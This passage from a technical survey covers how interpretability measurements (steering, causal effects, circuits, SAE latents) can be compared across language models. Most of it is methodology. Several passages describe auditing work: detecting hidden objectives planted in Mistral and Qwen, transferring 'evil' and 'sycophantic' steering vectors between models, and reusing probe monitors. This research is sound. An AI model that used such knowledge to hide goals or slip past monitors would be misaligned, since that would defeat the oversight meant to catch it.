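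To make steering strength comparable between models, researchers should report the length of the added steering vector, the typical length of the residual stream at the same site, and the standard deviation of the stream's projection onto the steering direction there. They should also report the layer, the steered tokens and how they chose the strength. If they include how many answers changed, and how many changed with a random direction, readers can tell when the steering was too weak to test anything.

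### Causal effects

Researchers also intervene on a component to estimate how much it contributes to an output. They often call the result the component's "effect" or "importance", although the common methods estimate different quantities. Suppose the output is a², where a is the component's activation, and a is 3 in the run of interest, 1 in a comparison run, and 2 on average over many texts.

| Method | Calculation | Effect |
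|---|---|---|
| Patching from the comparison run | 1² − 3² | −8 |
| Mean ablation | 2² − 3² | −5 |
| Zero ablation | 0² − 3² | −9 |
| Gradient attribution | 6 × (1 − 3) | −12 |

The gradient of a² at 3 is 6, and attribution patching applies that slope all the way from the starting point to the comparison value. This takes far fewer model runs than patching each component, but it is exact only if the output changes linearly between the two values. The other three calculations are exact, but they measure different quantities.

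Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats these methods as one measurement problem:

y = Ax + w

Each row of A describes an intervention, x contains the unknown effects, y contains the measured changes in the output, and w is the part of those changes that the linear prediction misses. For example, changing attention heads 2 and 5 together gives one equation with two unknowns, x₂ and x₅, in which the predicted change is a₂x₂ + a₅x₅. With enough different combinations, a researcher can solve for the separate effects. The methods estimate different quantities, so x can contain the effects of real replacements in one study and gradients in another.

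The size of the intervention affects w. Large interventions go beyond the range where the output changes roughly linearly, and very small ones magnify errors in the measured change, because the researcher divides that change by the size of the intervention.

Erramilli recommends starting with the simplest set of effects and testing its predictions on new interventions. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, gradients overestimated the effects of large interventions. Multiplying all the gradient estimates by one fitted number raised the share of variation they explained in the effects of new interventions (R²) from 0.818 to 0.960. Eight trial interventions were enough to reach 0.948.

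In GPT-2 Small, the separate effects of attention heads did not add up to their combined effect. Erramilli used prompts such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", where the answer is "Bob". Three heads push toward the right name, and two others push against names that the model already favors. Replacing the two opposing heads with their average outputs raised Bob's lead over Alice by 2.27 logits, while replacing the three supporting heads lowered it by 0.30. The sum predicts a rise of 1.97 when both groups are replaced, but the actual rise was 0.14, because the opposing heads have little to push against once the supporting heads are replaced. Accounting for this interaction reduced the average error on unseen combinations from 0.386 to 0.259.

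The effect of removing the three supporting heads also depended on the ablation method. Erramilli's figures imply that removing them lowered Bob's lead by 0.30 under mean ablation but raised it by about 0.12 under zero ablation. The interaction is the more robust finding because it was large under both methods (1.83 and 1.68).

In Qwen2.5-7B, separate effects alone predicted the results of new interventions with an R² of 0.983, and adding interactions did not detectably improve the predictions. This doesn't show that components interact less in Qwen than in GPT-2, because the GPT-2 test removed heads and measured a choice between names, while the Qwen test added directions at eight layers and measured the tendency to refuse. Erramilli accepts that the equation can't determine which components or texts to use. The equation helps comparisons mainly by requiring researchers to state those choices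 and check their predictions.

A single correction factor also can't fix gradient estimates that put components in the wrong order, because multiplying every estimate by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) cites evidence that the softmax in attention systematically biases gradient methods. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a fully trained model in which gradient estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects of patching.

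When the component is an SAE latent, its effect also depends on the dictionary. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much zeroing each one raised the loss. In the most affected models, about 47 of the top 50 latents had no close match in an SAE trained on the same model with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Many of the top latents helped reconstruct PC1, and each SAE split that reconstruction among its latents differently. After they excluded such latents from the ranking, 77.5 to 96 percent of the top 50 had a match.

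*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared latents that respond to a single word. Deleting matched latents had different effects in different SAE collections, even for the same base model. In 96 to 98 percent of cases in one collection, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank, so other parts of the model seem to have compensated.

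Comparing causal effects between models requires specifying at least the component, the replacement value, the output measure, the texts, and whether the researcher changed components one at a time or together. Researchers who estimate these effects from gradients also need to check the estimates against real interventions of the intended size in each model.

### Variation in discovered circuits

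Many researchers use these effects to find a circuit, a small set of connections between components that produces some behavior. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studies how much circuits vary with the data and the method. It uses edge attribution patching (EAP), a family of gradient methods. One version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. In the a² example, the gradient falls from 6 to 2, with an average of 4, so EAP-IG gives 4 × (1 − 3) = −8, the same as patching.

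In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of exact patching effects across inputs was about half their mean. For plain EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The team then resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and searched for a circuit in each sample. Overlap between circuits, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either), averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. It was higher, about 0.8, when the team generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. Changing the method's settings could reduce overlap much more. For one task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the typical circuit.

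Variation between inputs doesn't by itself make an average effect unreliable. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent inputs has a standard error of only 5 percent of the mean. The variation may also be real, since a component can matter for some inputs and not others. Much of the instability probably arises when the method turns scores into a yes-or-no choice, because a tiny change can move a connection across the threshold. Small differences also lower the overlap index more in small circuits, and some of these had only three to seven connections. If two circuits of six connections differ in one, they share five of seven distinct connections, so their overlap is 0.71.

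*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the threshold problem by repeating the search on many altered versions of the data and keeping only components that appear often enough. Across 40 runs with different seeds, the average overlap was 0.973 for 100 image classes. This is strong evidence that the procedure is repeatable, but it doesn't show that language-model circuits would be equally stable.

Scores for a circuit's quality can be misleading too. In one example from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a circuit's error in reproducing the full model's behavior was 0.267 with 31 connections but rose to about 80 as the circuit grew. So a lower error for one input than for another doesn't show that the first input's circuit is more complete.

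Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. When comparing models, the overlap between repeated searches within each model is more useful than a fixed threshold. If repeated searches in model A have an average overlap of 0.56, an overlap of 0.5 between comparable circuits in A and B is weak evidence of a difference. Researchers should report the overlap both within and between models, along with circuit sizes and search settings.

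## Can a reading in one model be converted into another model's terms?

A laboratory can convert one thermometer's readings into another's scale by putting both in the same water baths and recording pairs of readings. Researchers can do something similar with two language models by giving both the same texts and recording a reading from each, such as one for sentiment. This is a kind of calibration, but there is no standard for sentiment, so one model's readings have to serve as the reference, and any errors in them carry over into the conversion.

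Take the sentiment scores of 4 in model A and 900 in model B. Suppose that over 1,000 shared film reviews the scores in A have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the scores in B have a mean of 810 and a standard deviation of 90, and the correlation r between them is 0.8. The least-squares conversion is

reading in A's terms = 2 + r · 2 · (reading in B − 810)/90

This turns 900 into 3.6. The typical error is 2·√(1 − r²) = 1.2, so on this scale 900 is compatible with 4.

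The conversion forces the two averages to match, so it can show only that B's score for one review is unusually high or low given A's, not that B represents film reviews as more positive overall. The result also depends on the direction of conversion. Converting A's 4 into B's terms gives 882, because an imperfect prediction stays closer to the average. A correlation of 0.8 also doesn't prove that both scores track sentiment rather than, say, informal language.

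### Matching the text first

Paired readings have to come from the same point in the same text, but models with different tokenizers split that text differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solve this by comparing decoded strings. Their algorithm takes the next token from each model and, if the strings differ, adds tokens to whichever is shorter until they match. For example, if one tokenizer has "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the algorithm adds "9" to "198" to get a match. It then keeps each model's activation at the last token of each matching span, because by that point both models have processed the same text.

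The algorithm fully aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts for one pair of models and 991 for another. Most failures were chats with special characters, such as curly quotation marks and emoji. Ognev and colleagues extended the method to four models. About 93 percent of their four million windows needed only one token per model. The method failed partway through nine of 11,505 pieces of text. Seven of those contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, whose characters some tokenizers split across tokens, and the other two contained long strings of digits.

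Alignment therefore seems to add little error for English prose, but the conversion is untested on text that fails to align. Researchers also leave out some tokens on purpose. Jiralerspong and Bricken ignored any activation whose norm was more than twice the median in its batch, because some of Qwen's activations had norms ten times the median, especially at the first token. Their results therefore provide little evidence about such tokens.

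### Stitching maps

A stitching map predicts a whole activation in B from the activation in A:

x_B ≈ W x_A + b

Researchers fit the matrix W and the offset b on aligned tokens, usually by a form of linear regression, with A's activations as the reference for B's.

Steering directions and reading directions need different conversions. Suppose B's activations are the same as A's except that the first coordinate is ten times larger. To reproduce in B the effect of adding (1, 1) in A, a researcher must add (10, 1), which is W times the original direction. The offset b is not applied, because steering is a difference between two activations. But to recover the sum of A's two coordinates from B, the researcher must use weights of (0.1, 1). The cosine similarity between (10, 1) and (0.1, 1) is only 0.2, so a correctly converted steering direction can be a poor reading direction.

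Linear maps between real models lose a lot of detail. Ognev and colleagues used 1.7 million positions to fit maps between four models with about 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the maps explained an average of 61 percent of the variance in the target model. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, fitted maps between Llama-3.2-3B and nine other models. For the four models they kept, the maps explained 34 to 44 percent of the variance. Yet when they used a predicted activation to find the matching text among 4,096 candidates, they succeeded at least 98.6 percent of the time.

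A map can identify texts almost perfectly and still lose most of the variation that a reading might depend on. The error for one reading can also be much larger or smaller than the average error over the whole vector. A researcher who wants to convert sentiment scores should test the converted scores directly, on texts that were not used to fit the map.

For the other five models, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, the same retrieval test succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. The models split the same way with a Qwen model as the reference. Other researchers have built shared dictionaries that include Gemma and Mistral models, so these failures are not enough to conclude that the five models represent text in an incompatible way. The test also used one layer per model and a simple regression, which a few extreme activations can distort.

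### Crosscoders

A crosscoder replaces the direct map with a common list of latents. In the version that Jiralerspong and Bricken describe, each model has an encoder, and the program averages the two encoders' results before selecting latents:

z = BatchTopK((E_A x_A + E_B x_B)/2)

x̂_A = D_A z, x̂_B = D_B z

BatchTopK keeps the largest values in a batch of tokens, so that on average k latents are active per token. Each latent i has a single value z_i but two decoder vectors, one per model. The latent is the common reference, and any difference between the models has to appear in the decoder vectors. Researchers usually summarize it with the relative decoder norm:

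R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

A value of 0.5 means the latent's two decoder vectors are equally long, and a value near 1 means it contributes almost only to A.

This ratio, R, depends on each model's activation scale. Suppose a latent has decoder vectors of length 1 in both models, so R is 0.5. Rescaling B's residual stream by 225 leaves B's predictions unchanged but makes the matching decoder vector 225 times longer. R falls to 1/226, or about 0.004, and the shared latent now appears exclusive to B.

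Jiralerspong and Bricken prevent this by scaling both models' activations to the same median length, √((d_A + d_B)/2), which is 64 for two models with 4,096 coordinates. This removes the arbitrary unit, but one factor per model can't balance every latent. Suppose B's activations have a typical length of 64 and include a constant vector of length 60, perpendicular to the part that varies with the text. The varying part then has length √(64² − 60²), or about 22. If A has no such constant, a feature that makes up the same share of the varying part in both models gets a decoder vector almost three times as long in A, and R is about 0.74.

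The training objective adds another bias. A crosscoder has a limited number of latents and is trained to reduce the total error across both models. A latent that reduces the error by 3 in each model lowers the total more than one that reduces it by 5 in a single model, so training favours shared latents. The crosscoder will therefore miss some real differences between the models.

Older crosscoders can have the opposite problem. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) cites evidence that a sparsity penalty common in earlier crosscoders creates misleading model-specific latents. The penalty on each latent grows with the length of its decoder vectors in both models. Training can probably reduce the penalty by shrinking one vector to zero, even if that model still weakly represents the feature. BatchTopK does not use this penalty.

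### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken address the bias towards shared latents with the dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves 5 percent of its 131,072 latents for each model and shares the other 90 percent. A latent reserved for model A has no decoder vector for model B, so it cannot reduce the error in reconstructing B's activations. They used the design to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

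They first tested the dedicated design on artificial data with known answers. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions, made 2.5 percent of them exclusive to each of two artificial models, and distorted the second model's directions with a random linear map and an offset. The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It usually also raised more false alarms, which they accept for safety audits because missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm. The test favours crosscoders because a linear map links the shared concepts exactly, which is unlikely between real models.

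The researchers next tested whether the shared latents could convert a steering vector from Llama to Qwen. They took Llama vectors for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behavior, which an earlier method had found without a crosscoder. For each vector, they selected the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity to it, then averaged the corresponding Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by that similarity. No single latent was close to any of the original vectors (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38), so the crosscoder had not already learned any of them as a single latent. When steered with the translated sycophantic vector, Qwen gave flattering replies much like Llama's.

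This is reasonable evidence that the shared latents can convert a vector's direction, but not that they can convert its strength. In the last step, Jiralerspong and Bricken gave the translated vector the same length as the original, so their method assumes the strength should be the same in both models rather than calculating it.

They also wanted a test of exclusivity that didn't rely on the crosscoder. For each latent, they used a separately trained stitching map to convert its decoder vector for use in the other model, then steered both models at eleven strengths with three open-ended prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similarly the two models behaved from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Latents reserved by the dedicated design scored 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's most one-sided latents did.

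A score of 5 can mean that the second model lacks the feature, or that the stitching map failed to convert it. One latent with this score steers Llama towards talk of floating islands, but Qwen probably represents floating islands too. The stated conversion formula also adds the map's offset b to the decoder vector. If the code does the same, every converted vector contains a part unrelated to its feature, which would make features look more exclusive than they are. Shared latents are a useful control, because a high score for one suggests that the conversion failed.

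Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations, since Llama may well have the concept behind a Qwen-exclusive latent without a matching direction for it. They also report that most exclusive latents don't reflect meaningful differences in behavior, and they recommend the method for screening. Some of the latents it found do affect behavior. Steering with one latent in Qwen changed how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but had almost no effect in Llama. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they hadn't expected.

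### SharedSAE

A crosscoder computes one value of z from both models, so it doesn't provide two readings to compare. Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE to give each model its own readings on a common list of 32,768 latents. They trained it on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, at about 85 percent of each model's depth. A training step works as follows:

1. All four models read the same text, and the program records their activations at the end of a matched window.
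2. Each model's encoder turns its activation into a code, a list with one non-negative value per latent.
3. Half the time, the program divides each code by its length, adds the four codes together, and selects the 128 latents with the largest totals. The other half of the time, one randomly chosen model selects the latents alone.
4. Each model keeps its own values for the selected latents, and its decoder uses them to rebuild its activation.
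5. The program also rescales each model's code to the length of every other model's code and passes it through that model's decoder, to rebuild that model's activation.
6. Training reduces the errors from steps 4 and 5, measured relative to the squared length of the activation. A small extra term revives latents that have stopped responding.

The division in step 3 prevents one model's code from determining which latents are selected just because its values are larger. Suppose model A's code is (3, 4, 0) and model B's is (0, 300, 400). Their sum is (3, 304, 400), so the third latent has the largest total even though A doesn't use it. Dividing each code by its length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). These sum to (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), so the second latent, which both models use, now has the largest total.

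Typical activation lengths differ by three orders of magnitude across these four models. In an earlier, smaller version without the division, Gemma had 93 percent of the vote, Qwen had 7 percent, and Llama and OLMo had almost none. With the division, each had about a quarter. Average reconstruction rose only from 91.9 to 93.0 percent of what separate SAEs achieved, so a researcher who checked only that score could easily have missed the problem.

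The final version explained 80.3 percent of the variance on average when latents were selected independently for each model. Separate SAEs explained 83.1 percent, so sharing preserved 96.6 percent of that figure.

SharedSAE also converts activations by passing one model's code through another model's decoder. With a fixed scale factor for each pair of models, the converted activations recovered 94 percent of the target model's loss on average, compared with 95 to 97 percent for the target's own code. The conversion looks less accurate by a stricter measure, divergence from the target's normal predictions, which was 0.45 to 0.65, roughly double the 0.27 to 0.32 for the target's own code.

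Ognev and colleagues also found that the shared code explained 73 percent of the variance in the target, compared with 61 percent for their stitching maps. But their variance scores for converted codes use the length of the target's own code at each token, which a real conversion would have to predict. In the earlier version, replacing that length with one learned constant per model lowered the score from 0.602 to 0.545. Part of the shared code's lead over the stitching maps may therefore come from this extra information.

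A new model can be added by freezing the dictionary and training only an encoder and a decoder for that model. This worked even for Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid in which three of every four layers use linear attention. When Qwen3.5-2B's encoder selected latents alone, it reached 97.2 percent of the explained variance of the model's own separate SAE. The encoder had to be trained to select alone, which raised the explained variance from 35 percent to 78 percent.

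### Similar descriptions, different effects

Two models can activate the same-numbered latent in similar contexts but use the information differently. In SharedSAE, the models are much more similar in what activates a latent than in what the latent causes.

| Comparison between models | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Labels written separately for each model | Same concept for 88 of 90 latents |
| How clearly a description fits the latent | Correlation of 0.93 |
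| How well changing the latent produces the described behavior | Correlation of 0.37 |
| Score for the latent's effect on outputs | Correlation of 0.48 |
| The 30 tokens that the latent most promotes | Median overlap of 0.19 |

The result for labels is impressive, but Ognev and colleagues drew most of the 90 latents from a group they had chosen partly because its values correlated well between models. In a broader sample of 100 latents, only 10.6 percent of latent-model pairs had a shared description that met their standard for clarity. The shared dictionary isn't unusually hard to describe, since separate SAEs reached only 4.1 to 10.2 percent, but most of its latents have no clear label to transfer.

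The overlap of 0.19 is low but far above the zero found for mismatched latents. It is also an underestimate, because one latent promoted geological terms in English in Gemma and in Chinese in Qwen. In a steering test with 12 latents, the dose in each model was a multiple of the latent's usual strong activation in that model. A dose of 1 raised the share of texts containing the intended concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, while random latents changed it by at most 4 points. Latents for broad topics, such as geology, worked in several models, but those that detect particular words, such as names of months, never did.

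A description of a latent transfers between models more safely than a causal claim about it. If a latent labelled "deception" raises the rate of false statements in one model, the label may also suit a latent in another model, but the researcher has to repeat the intervention there to find out whether it has the same effect.

### Can a shared instrument create the agreement it reports?

The objection is that SharedSAE's training rewards agreement, so any agreement found afterwards may reflect the training more than the models. Joint selection alone can produce high correlations. Suppose a latent is on in both models at the same 1 percent of tokens, and at those tokens each model's value is independently 1 or 3 with equal probability. Because both values are zero everywhere else, the correlation over all tokens is 0.80.

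Ognev and colleagues tested for this by letting each model select its latents independently. They compared SharedSAE with two earlier designs, SPARC and USAE. SPARC also lets all models vote, but it scales the input activations instead of the votes. USAE picks one model at random to encode each batch, and every model decodes the result. They also trained separate SAEs and matched each latent with the most correlated latent in another model. The table gives the median correlation per latent.

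| Dictionary | All models select together | Each model selects alone |
|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| USAE | Not applicable | 0.000 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | Not applicable | 0.428 |

SPARC is ahead with joint selection but far behind without it. A researcher who saw only the joint-selection results would choose SPARC, even though its agreement depends more on the shared choice of latents.

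SPARC's median correlation of zero, though, came from pairs without Gemma, where thousands of rarely active latents pulled the median down. When Gemma selected latents on its own, it used only about 7,700, while OLMo used about 31,000. In pairs with Gemma, only that smaller set counted, and the median correlation was 0.74 to 0.77. At a typical token, SPARC's four models still shared 49 of their 128 selected latents, compared with 59 for SharedSAE.

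When each model selects on its own, the measurement no longer reflects a joint choice, but the encoders have still been trained to agree. In the earlier version, the correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698 when training no longer included rebuilding one model's activations from another's code, and even then the models were trained with shared selections. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the training target, and this experiment can't show how much would remain without any pressure to agree.

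Ognev and colleagues reply that the solo correlation was 0.72 on Wikipedia text, which the dictionary had not seen in training. In artificial data with 512 known concepts, a shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as free matching did, while recovery collapsed in a control without sharing. They also compared the geometry of the decoder vectors, which involves no selection of latents. The similarity between models was 0.31, against 0.00 for shuffled pairs, so the agreement is real but weaker than the correlations suggest.

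They also argue that the objection doesn't apply to their experiments with new models, because the dictionary was already frozen. This argument is less convincing, since each new model's encoder and decoder learn from latents that the original models selected. The evidence from descriptions and causal effects is stronger, because neither was a training objective. It makes it unlikely that the agreement is purely an artifact, though it doesn't validate the figure of 0.785 as a measure of how much the models share. A useful control would be to attach a model with random weights to the frozen dictionary and measure the agreement.

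### Using several models as the reference

Wu and Che make a panel of four models the reference. They train a joint dictionary, which they call an atlas, on the panel, describe its latents once, and attach a new model by fitting only a linear decoder:

x̂_new = D_new z_panel

The values in z_panel come entirely from the panel's activations, so a latent that is active at 7 on some text has that same value for every attached model. A new model contributes only its decoder vectors. The atlas therefore compares how strongly a latent is associated with each model's activations, not how active it is in each model.

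Wu and Che divide each decoder vector's length by the model's median length and take the logarithm, so a uniform rescaling cancels out. But they skip the division when they compare whole profiles of log lengths by cosine similarity, so differences in scale can affect those results. For example, two identical profiles (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 1, but a uniform rescaling that adds 3 to both entries of one profile reduces it to 0.32.

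Wu and Che built two atlases from a set of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one without Mistral and the other without Qwen2.5. Replacing Qwen's activations with the atlas's reconstruction disturbed Qwen's predictions about seven times as much when the atlas was built without Qwen as when it was built with Qwen. They conclude that much of Qwen lies outside what the other four models cover.

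That is plausible, but by the variance scores, leaving a model out of the panel hurt Mistral's fit slightly more. Mistral's unexplained share rose from 35 to 59 percent, while Qwen's rose from 53 to 73 percent. Part of the loss also has a simpler cause, which is that only panel members' activations help determine z_panel. An outsider would therefore fit less well even if it had no unusual features.

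The part that the atlas can't rebuild, x_new − D_new z_panel, may still contain useful evidence. Wu and Che trained Mistral and Qwen to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and fitted a small SAE to this remainder. Its top-ranked latent matched the planted objective in all six runs. For Mistral, the best match ranked 12th on average in a newly trained SAE and 9th in a crosscoder. This is good evidence that the method can find a planted difference. Outside such tests, a latent in the remainder is unusual only relative to the panel. Wu and Che acknowledge that if the panel included models closer to Qwen, the atlas might be able to rebuild the political framing they found in Qwen's remainder.

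Kim and colleagues use an average of models as the reference. For each model, they standardize every coordinate, then whiten the activations to even out their variance. A linear adapter carries the result into a common space with 3,072 coordinates, and a second adapter carries it back. Small networks shared by all the models complete the conversion. They trained this system on four models from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families. For a new model, they freeze everything else and train its two adapters so that its position in the common space approaches the average of the four originals:

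c(x) = (z₁(x) + z₂(x) + z₃(x) + z₄(x))/4

An average of four language models has no independent standard to check it against, so an error common to all four would become part of the scale. International timekeeping also starts from an average of many clocks, but laboratories check that average against frequency standards that realize the definition of the second.

Whitening also largely removes differences in scale between models. Suppose sentiment scores have a standard deviation of 2 in model A and 90 in model B. After whitening, a score one standard deviation above the average has a similar size in both models, even if sentiment affects one model's computation more than the other's.

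The common space works well for classification. Kim and colleagues trained nine probes, for properties such as toxicity and sentiment, on the four original models and applied them unchanged to OLMo-2-7B. The average AUROC, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.959 in OLMo and 0.966 in the original models. So a developer could plausibly reuse a monitor after replacing a model, at least if the new model passes the initial screening.

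The conversion reproduces the activations themselves less accurately. After being converted into the common space and back, OLMo's activations kept 73 percent of their normalized variance, compared with at least 98 percent for the four original models. Some loss is unavoidable because OLMo has 4,096 coordinates, more than the common space. Still, the converted activations could be used to identify the right text more than 99 percent of the time.

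Conversion can also fail on one property even when average accuracy is high. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues converted activations into the terms of Qwen2.5-7B, which already had a tool for describing activations in words. A classifier then used only those descriptions to identify which of the nine properties each text came from. For OLMo, it was right 84.9 percent of the time overall but recognized only 6 percent of the sentiment examples. The sentiment probe in the common space had worked well for OLMo (AUROC 0.968), so the information was probably lost in the conversion from that space to Qwen's terms or in the description.

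## What do claims of universal features establish?

In SharedSAE, the inputs that activate a latent were far more similar across models than the effects the latent causes. Researchers could call either similarity a "universal feature". The phrase covers at least four claims about separately trained models. Each claim needs its own measurement and its own null comparison, which is the score the same procedure would give if the claim were false.

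| Claim | Measurand | Suitable null comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two units respond to the same inputs | Correlation of their activations over the same tokens | Best correlation that the same search finds after shuffling one model's texts |
| Two models have the same geometry | Agreement between the distances among the same items in each model | Score after shuffling which item is which, and score for models with random weights |
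| A feature has the same causal role | Agreement between the output changes that matched interventions produce | The same interventions on random units that are active equally often |
| Two models run the same algorithm | Accuracy with which one step-by-step description predicts both models under new interventions | Accuracy of a rival description that explains the normal outputs equally well |

Each claim ends in a judgment that two things belong to the same class, which JCGM would call an examination.

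Evidence that two models are alike in one respect is often weak evidence that they are alike in another. For example, a latent for French text may make French words more likely in one model, while the later layers of another model don't use the matching latent. Two models can also both add numbers correctly even if one carries digits and the other recalls memorized sums.

### How well does a model match itself?

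Before comparing two models, a researcher should know how well the procedure matches one model with itself. SAEs trained on the same model often match poorly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs, and only the random starting weights differed.

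An SAE's latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

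Adding more training runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the others. Some of these latents had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in another SAE responded to groups of characters inside longer words. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that a second run would find the same latent.

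Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent separately. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often a latent reappears:

p = (number of other SAEs that contain a match) / 95

A match here means a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average p was about 0.75. Roughly 52 percent of the latents were stable, with a p of at least 0.95, and 10 percent were unstable, with a p of at most 0.05.

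The figures of 75 and 42 percent don't contradict each other, because the models, sites and matching rules differ. A repeatability figure is incomplete without its matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both kinds of score separately: the fraction of latents whose best decoder match exceeds 0.7, and the stricter fraction for which the encoder and decoder also agree on the partner.

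In GPT-2, deleting a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted more of the unstable latents to compensate for those latents being active less often.

Some of the instability may come from the choice of axes. Suppose one SAE has four latents that point along the four coordinate axes, and another has latents pointing along (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7. Comparing latents one by one would therefore suggest that the SAEs found nothing in common, even though both sets span the same four-dimensional space.

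Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other SAEs well, and a classifier trained to recognize unstable latents in one SAE worked about equally well on another. They also created artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that lay in a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

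This is good evidence for the mechanism, although "low-rank subspace" may suggest something smaller than they found. By their measure, the unstable latents occupied about 60 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60 percent of the squared length of a typical random vector. They also don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

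More training data helps, but it affects different scores at different rates. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Recovered loss was already close to that of the larger runs with the smallest budget. The match between latents, here for BatchTopK SAEs, improved much later:

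| Training activations | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Both cosines also exceed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Even these figures may overstate repeatability. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely for dictionaries with at least 16,000 latents unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from one random seed, which probably made latents in neighboring layers look more alike.

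Ghosh and colleagues also prove when two SAEs should converge on the same latents. The SAEs must share a training objective, have enough data and reach the best solution. Every best solution must also contain the same latents. This last condition fails if several sets of axes describe the data equally well, and more data can't fix it. That may explain why the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 leveled off at about 8 percent, even with 10 billion training tokens.

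Changing the SAE design can improve repeatability but reduce the variance explained. In GPT-2, less than 1 percent of latents were unstable when the SAE used a traditional sparsity penalty, but it explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for an SAE with a fixed number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from latents that recurred across many runs. These were more stable and explained nearly as much variance as the originals, but making one requires training several SAEs first.

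As with circuits, disagreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they differ unless it exceeds the disagreement between runs on one model. If a matching rule matches 40 percent of latents between models A and B, but only 42 percent between two SAEs for A, the unmatched latents are no evidence that the models differ.

### Universal neurons

Neurons avoid the problem of SAE seeds because researchers can measure them directly, without training an SAE. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models that started from different random weights. It calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons in different models over 100 million tokens, and found that 1 to 5 percent of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs. Most of the universal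 neurons had a clear interpretation.

This supports the claim about inputs for only 1 to 5 percent of neurons. The rest may represent different things in each model, or the models may spread the same features over different combinations of neurons. Correlations between single neurons can't distinguish these explanations.

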